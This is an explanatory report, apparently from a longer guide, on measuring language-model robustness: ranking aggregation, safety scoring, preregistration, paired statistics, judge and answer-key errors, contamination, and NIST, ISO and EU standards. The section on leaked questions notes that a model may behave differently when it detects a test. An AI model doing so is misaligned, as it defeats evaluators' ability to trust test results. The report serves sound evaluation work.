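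At least one such circle appeared in 51 of 57 subjects, but this overstates how common circles are because the search covered many combinations of models and measures. In a broader test with three to five models at a time, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases. This fell to 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, because accuracy and efficiency often conflict. A robustness profile that mixes very different properties may therefore have more circles than one with several measures of accuracy.

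Gordienko and colleagues also show that adding a model can change the order of the others in real rankings. When they averaged 15 models' ranks on world history questions and then added Llama-2, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

One recommendation is to test whether majority voting across the measures gives a consistent ranking of the models and, if so, to report that ranking. Otherwise, the evaluator should look for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, the evaluator reports a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and chooses from it according to the needs of the application. Of 80 non-language datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had an outright winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that excluded at least one model.

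Win rates have the advantage of being harder to rig by training a model on the test data. Memorizing one test can raise a model's average score a lot, but it only lets the model win that one test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to the top of a leaderboard. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the median was 78% of the subjects under mean win rate and 28% under the arithmetic mean. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks, the medians were 92% and 54%. The calculation keeps the list of competing models fixed, so it does not cover manipulation by adding weak models.

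HELM originally used mean win rates across scenarios, calculated for one metric at a time, so it ranked models separately on accuracy, robustness and fairness and gave no single verdict. More recent HELM leaderboards, including the one for long documents and one for Arabic from December 2025, report a mean score instead. Adding other models to a leaderboard doesn't change a model's mean score, but tasks with a wide spread of scores influence it more, as the summarization results show. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project has been in maintenance mode since June 2026.

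### Keeping severe failures out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's overall reliability as the plain average of its consistency, robustness and predictability. The individual metrics within these dimensions therefore have different weights. The Brier score makes up a third of the total, while robustness to paraphrases makes up a ninth. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other uses may need other weights. For open-ended creative work, for example, they suggest that users can leave out the metrics for whether an agent takes the same steps each time.

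They keep safety out of the average because it could hide rare but severe failures. Their safety score is

$$\text{safety}=1-P(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity of violations},$$

where severity is 0.25 for minor violations, 0.5 for medium ones and 1 for the most serious. An agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If its consistency, robustness and predictability are all 0.80, adding safety as a fourth dimension would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The agent would look more reliable because its catastrophes are rare.

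Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so improvements elsewhere cannot compensate for a decline in safety. But the safety score is itself an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that commits only minor violations, on 4% of tasks, also scores 0.99. A limit on how often serious violations occur would distinguish the two agents.

### Different verdicts for different uses

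Suppose one company wants a model to answer patients' medical questions and another wants one to help office workers draft letters. They could reasonably choose these weights for models A and B:

| | Performance | Consistency | Calibration | Fairness | Factuality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Drafting | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

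Factuality gets the most weight in the medical service because a false statement about a drug can injure a patient, who usually can't check it. Calibration matters because the service passes uncertain answers to a nurse. Consistency gets little weight in the drafting assistant because the worker supplies the facts and reads each letter before sending it, and some variation between drafts is useful. Fairness gets more weight because the letters may include job references, and the worker could miss a stereotype on a quick read.

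Giving factuality a weight of 0.4 does not fully protect patients, because a model with a factuality of 0.60 and perfect scores on the other four measures would score 0.84 and beat B. The medical service therefore also needs a threshold for factuality, such as 0.80, which A fails regardless of its other scores. It might set another for worst-group accuracy among its patients. The drafting company could set a much lower threshold for factuality, perhaps 0.50, and keep a stricter one for fairness.

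A company can easily adjust the weights until its preferred model wins. If the other four measures share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once factuality has more than about 30% of the total. Both 25% and 35% would be easy to defend, so each company should set its weights and thresholds before it sees the results.

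## Running and reporting a standard evaluation

The weights and thresholds belong in a written plan that the evaluator finishes before the first run. Researchers call this preregistration, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends it for AI evaluations. The network is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its document mainly covers capability tests, so the procedure below adapts the advice to robustness.

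1. **State the use and the failures that matter.** A railway company might worry most about wrong departure times and about worse answers for passengers who write in a second language. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They count an unauthorized action as a failure even if the outcome is right, and a justified abstention as a success.

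2. **Choose the properties and stresses.** Each failure should lead to at least one measure. The company can set the rate of typing errors from real messages instead of using a generator's default. It should also write down the largest loss it would accept.

3. **Fix the model version and settings.** The record should include the provider, temperature, reasoning effort, full prompt and safeguards. Providers may serve the same model with different numerical precision or limits on text length, so a few clean results should be compared with published scores to catch a faulty set-up.

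4. **Adjust the prompt on separate questions.** The International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported results, but adds that the absolute numbers matter more. A robustness test of a finished product needs little tuning. Giving up three quarters of the questions would double the margin of error for no benefit.

5. **Run clean and stressed versions in pairs.** Both versions of a question should use the same settings and run close together in time, so that a change in the provider's service affects both. A trial with a handful of questions will catch most software faults cheaply.

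6. **Repeat the runs.** The clean version needs as many repeats as the stressed one, because it supplies the baseline.

7. **Report the whole profile with margins of error.** The evaluator should also keep every prompt, answer and judge's decision, so that others can check the result.

8. **Set conditions for retesting.** Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, policy, tools or workflow change. A provider can also change its service without notice, so the company could rerun the clean questions every month and repeat the full test if accuracy moves by more than chance would explain.

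### Why pairing helps

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with and without typing errors. With the errors, 40 answers go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 4 points, from 82% to 78%. If b answers get worse, c get better and n is the number of questions, then

$$\text{drop}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{95\% margin}=\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The margin of error is 3.0 points, so the data are compatible with a drop of 1 to 7 points. An evaluator who treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would get a margin of 5.0 points and could not rule out that the typing errors had no effect.

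Pairing helps because most of the uncertainty in an accuracy score comes from which questions happen to be in the test. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out when we subtract one from the other. Without pairing, we would need about 1,350 questions in each condition to get the same 3-point margin.

### Repeated runs and repeated wordings

Some of the 60 changed answers would have changed if the clean version had been rerun. If two clean runs differ on 40 of the 500 questions, and the stressed version is equally variable, about two thirds of the variance in the paired differences comes from run-to-run noise. Averaging five clean and five stressed runs per question would reduce the margin of error from 3.0 to 2.0 points.

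The same 5,000 calls would cover one clean and one stressed run of 2,500 different questions, with a margin of 1.3 points. If good questions are easy to obtain, adding questions is therefore a better way to measure a drop than adding repeats. But a single run cannot measure consistency, so a standard evaluation also needs some repeats.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published AI 800-3, a report that distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Asking the same questions repeatedly reduces the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark and part of the uncertainty about accuracy on the wider set, but only adding questions can remove the rest. NIST estimates both accuracies with mixed models, a kind of regression that separates the sources of variation, and tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

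Paraphrases are also a poor substitute for new questions. If a model doesn't know when the first train leaves, it will probably fail all five wordings of that question, so the five failures amount to little more than one piece of evidence. When each question has m wordings and the results for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of r, n prompts are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

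independent ones. With 100 questions in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.6, the 500 prompts are worth about 147. At 80% accuracy, the true margin is 6.5 points, whereas the usual formula for 500 independent prompts gives 3.5.

The remedy is to average the results for each question, then calculate the margin over the 100 averages. The same applies to several questions about one passage or several turns of one conversation.

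### How many model calls it takes

These are two possible designs for a single model:

| | Small version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Main questions | 200 questions × 4 conditions × 3 runs = 2,400 | 500 questions × 10 conditions × 5 runs = 25,000 |
| Fairness | 100 questions × 2 group versions × 2 conditions × 3 runs = 1,200 | 500 questions × 2 group versions × 3 conditions × 5 runs = 15,000 |
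| Factuality | 100 questions × 2 conditions × 3 runs = 600 | 500 questions × 3 conditions × 5 runs = 7,500 |
| Attacks | None | 200 harmful requests × 50 attempts = 10,000 |
| Calls to the tested model | 4,200 | 57,500 |
| Calls to a judge model | 600 | 17,500 |

The small version has four conditions: clean questions, a paraphrase, typing errors and reordered options. The full version has clean questions, five paraphrases, two rates of typing errors, reordered options and an irrelevant document. The main questions cover performance, consistency and calibration together if the model states its confidence with every answer.

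If variability is the same as in the example above, the small version measures a drop in accuracy with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. It can therefore detect a large drop when users misspell words, but not a drop of two points. Its fairness results are even less precise because they come from only 100 questions.

The full version produces about 30 comparisons between clean and stressed results. Even if no stress had any effect, one or two would probably fall outside their 95% margins by chance. The plan should therefore name the few comparisons that will decide the verdict.

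Testing agents takes many more calls, because one task can require dozens. At 20 calls per task, the small version would need 84,000 calls. Rabanser and colleagues kept their test manageable by using few tasks, with five runs and five paraphrases of each.

### Errors by the judge and in the answer key

A judge model's errors can change the measured effect of a stress. Suppose true accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Measured accuracy would fall from 78% to 69.5%, a drop of 8.5 points instead of 10.

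The judge's errors can also exaggerate the drop. If the judge is given the misspelled question and therefore accepts only 90% of right answers in the stressed condition, the reported drop is 12 points. Evaluators should give the judge the original question in both conditions and have people mark a random sample of answers from each.

The International Network suggests using several judges, measuring how often they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this method, the judge marks every answer, people mark a sample, and the evaluator adjusts the judge's overall score by the average difference between the two sets of marks on the sample. If the judge's overall score is 78% but its marks on the sample average 2 points lower than people's, the corrected score is 80%. The margin of error then has to include the uncertainty from the sample.

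Errors in the answer key distort some measures more than others. Suppose a model answers 90% of clean questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the key is wrong for a tenth of the questions and the model's answers never match the wrong entries, its measured accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.09.

If the agent's true accuracy under stress is 80%, the measured figure is 72%. The measured drop is 9 points instead of 10, and the retention ratio is 0.89 either way. Outcome consistency may not change, because the agent appears to always fail a task that it always solves.

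Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that removing faulty tasks from τ-bench improved calibration the most but did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that benchmark errors can distort reliability metrics more severely than accuracy. The τ-bench results support this for calibration, but not for reliability in general.

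An evaluator can find wrong answer keys quickly by checking questions where several strong models give the same answer but the key differs. Correcting only those keys would favour the models, because answers that happen to match a wrong key would still count as correct. The evaluator should therefore also check a random sample of questions.

### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Having seen the test questions in training inflates a model's clean score, so its score may drop on paraphrases because it memorized answers to the original questions rather than because it is sensitive to wording. If the paraphrases were also in the training data, the model may look more robust than it is.

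Unpublished questions are the best protection against a model having trained on the test. AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that NIST (2026) launched in July, tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment. A company can also write its own questions, but should check whether the model's provider stores prompts and may train on them.

A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST regards whether to allow internet access as a particularly consequential choice. Turning it off is simplest, but if a product normally searches the web, the test no longer reflects how people use it. In that case, the evaluator can keep search on and check the logs for visits to pages that contain the test.

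Developers can also tune a model to a published stress. Suppose a model loses 2 points with a well-known typing-error generator but 9 points with a new one that makes errors at the same rate. The new generator may produce harder errors, so the evaluator should run other models on both. If those models lose about as much with one generator as with the other, the first model has probably adapted to the particular errors the published generator makes. Evaluators can make this check possible by keeping one stress secret until the test.

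Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. According to the International Network, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if it never mentions that it noticed. Robustness tests could be especially vulnerable to this, because heavy artificial misspelling doesn't look like ordinary typing. Errors copied from real messages would be harder for a model to recognise as a test.

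### What existing standards require

The most relevant official guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31, and the International Network was still citing that first draft in July. NIST's latest evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is from November and covers a different subject.

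AI 800-2 describes voluntary practices for setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results. According to Smith, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark measured. It focuses on capabilities, though NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness.

In their comment, the Princeton researchers acknowledge that the draft covers repeated trials and sensitivity to prompts, but object that it treats repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ask NIST to make several runs a basic requirement and to add a practice for eliciting confidence, which the draft lacks. The researchers are promoting their own metrics, but both requests are reasonable, because an evaluator cannot measure consistency without repeated runs or calibration without confidence estimates.

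NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a more general draft, AI 200-2, whose comment period closed on October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Under the framework, an organization states its objectives, builds a set of tests around them, runs the tests and interprets the evidence.

The framework has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) considers this a strength, because organizations can become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. But two companies can both follow the framework and publish results that can't be compared.

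ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a network's output stays stable for every input in a defined range. This kind of proof matches the strict definition of robustness, which specifies a domain and a tolerance. But such proofs become much harder as networks grow, and it is difficult to define a range that contains every acceptable paraphrase of a sentence. A later project for a third part covers statistical methods, which suit language models better.

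AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a model gives unsafe responses to prompts in 12 hazard categories and grades the model from poor to excellent. Some of the prompts are secret, which limits how far developers can tune models to the test. A separate jailbreak benchmark reports the "resilience gap", the absolute drop in a model's safety score when it is attacked.

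Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers' instructions for use must include the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article sets no minimum score.

The duties for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have the job of writing harmonised standards that turn the article into specific requirements. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard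 covers.

The table compares how far each text covers the five families. "Optional" means that evaluators can include the family if it fits their objectives.

| Text | Performance | Consistency | Calibration | Fairness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Main subject | Partly, through repeated trials | No practice for eliciting confidence | Optional | Optional |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional |
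| International Network | Main subject | Partly, through repeated trials | Only for the judge | Optional | Optional |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Main subject | Partly, as stability of outputs | Not a focus | Not a focus | Not a focus |
| AILuminate | Only safe responses | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Required | Partly, as steady performance over time | Not named | Only biased feedback loops | Not named |

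An evaluator could follow any of these texts without reporting whether a model's confidence is reliable under stress. Article 15 of the AI Act does not require comparing accuracy between groups, though other articles deal with bias, for example in training data.

### A one-page reporting template

The template has one table for the set-up and a separate results table for each stress. The entries are invented and describe the railway company's test.

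| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Answers passengers' timetable questions without staff review |
| Failures that matter | Wrong times; worse answers for people writing in a second language |
| Acceptable loss | At most 5 points of accuracy, set before testing |
| Model | Exact version, provider and test dates |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and safeguards; web search off; full prompt attached |
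| Questions | 500 unpublished questions, plus 40 others for adjusting the prompt |
| Stress | Typing errors at the rate found in real messages; 97 of 100 sampled questions kept their meaning |
| Runs | Five clean and five stressed runs per question, in mixed order |
| Marking | Judge model, checked against 200 human-marked answers per condition |
| Answer key | 100 random questions checked, two errors found, then all 500 checked and corrected |
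| Missing answers | Timeouts rerun once, then counted as wrong; refusals counted as declined |
| Retest | After any change to the model, prompt or timetable format, or if monthly clean accuracy moves by more than 3 points |
| Verdict | Undecided: the loss of accuracy could be anywhere from 2 to 6 points, and the limit is 5 |

| Family | Measure | Clean | Typing errors | Change, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
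| Performance | Accuracy, all questions | 82% | 78% | −4 ± 2 points |
| Consistency | Consistency rate over five runs | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Calibration | Calibration error on answered questions | 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 ± 0.02 |
| | Average confidence | 92% | 92% | 0 ± 1 point |
| | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.01 ± 0.04 |
| Fairness | Accuracy for second-language writers | 81% | 76% | −5 ± 2 points |
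| | Gap between first- and second-language writers | 1 point | 3 points | +2 ± 3 points |
| Factuality | Wrong answers, all questions | 12% | 15% | +3 ± 2 points |
| | Declined | 6% | 7% | +1 ± 1 point |
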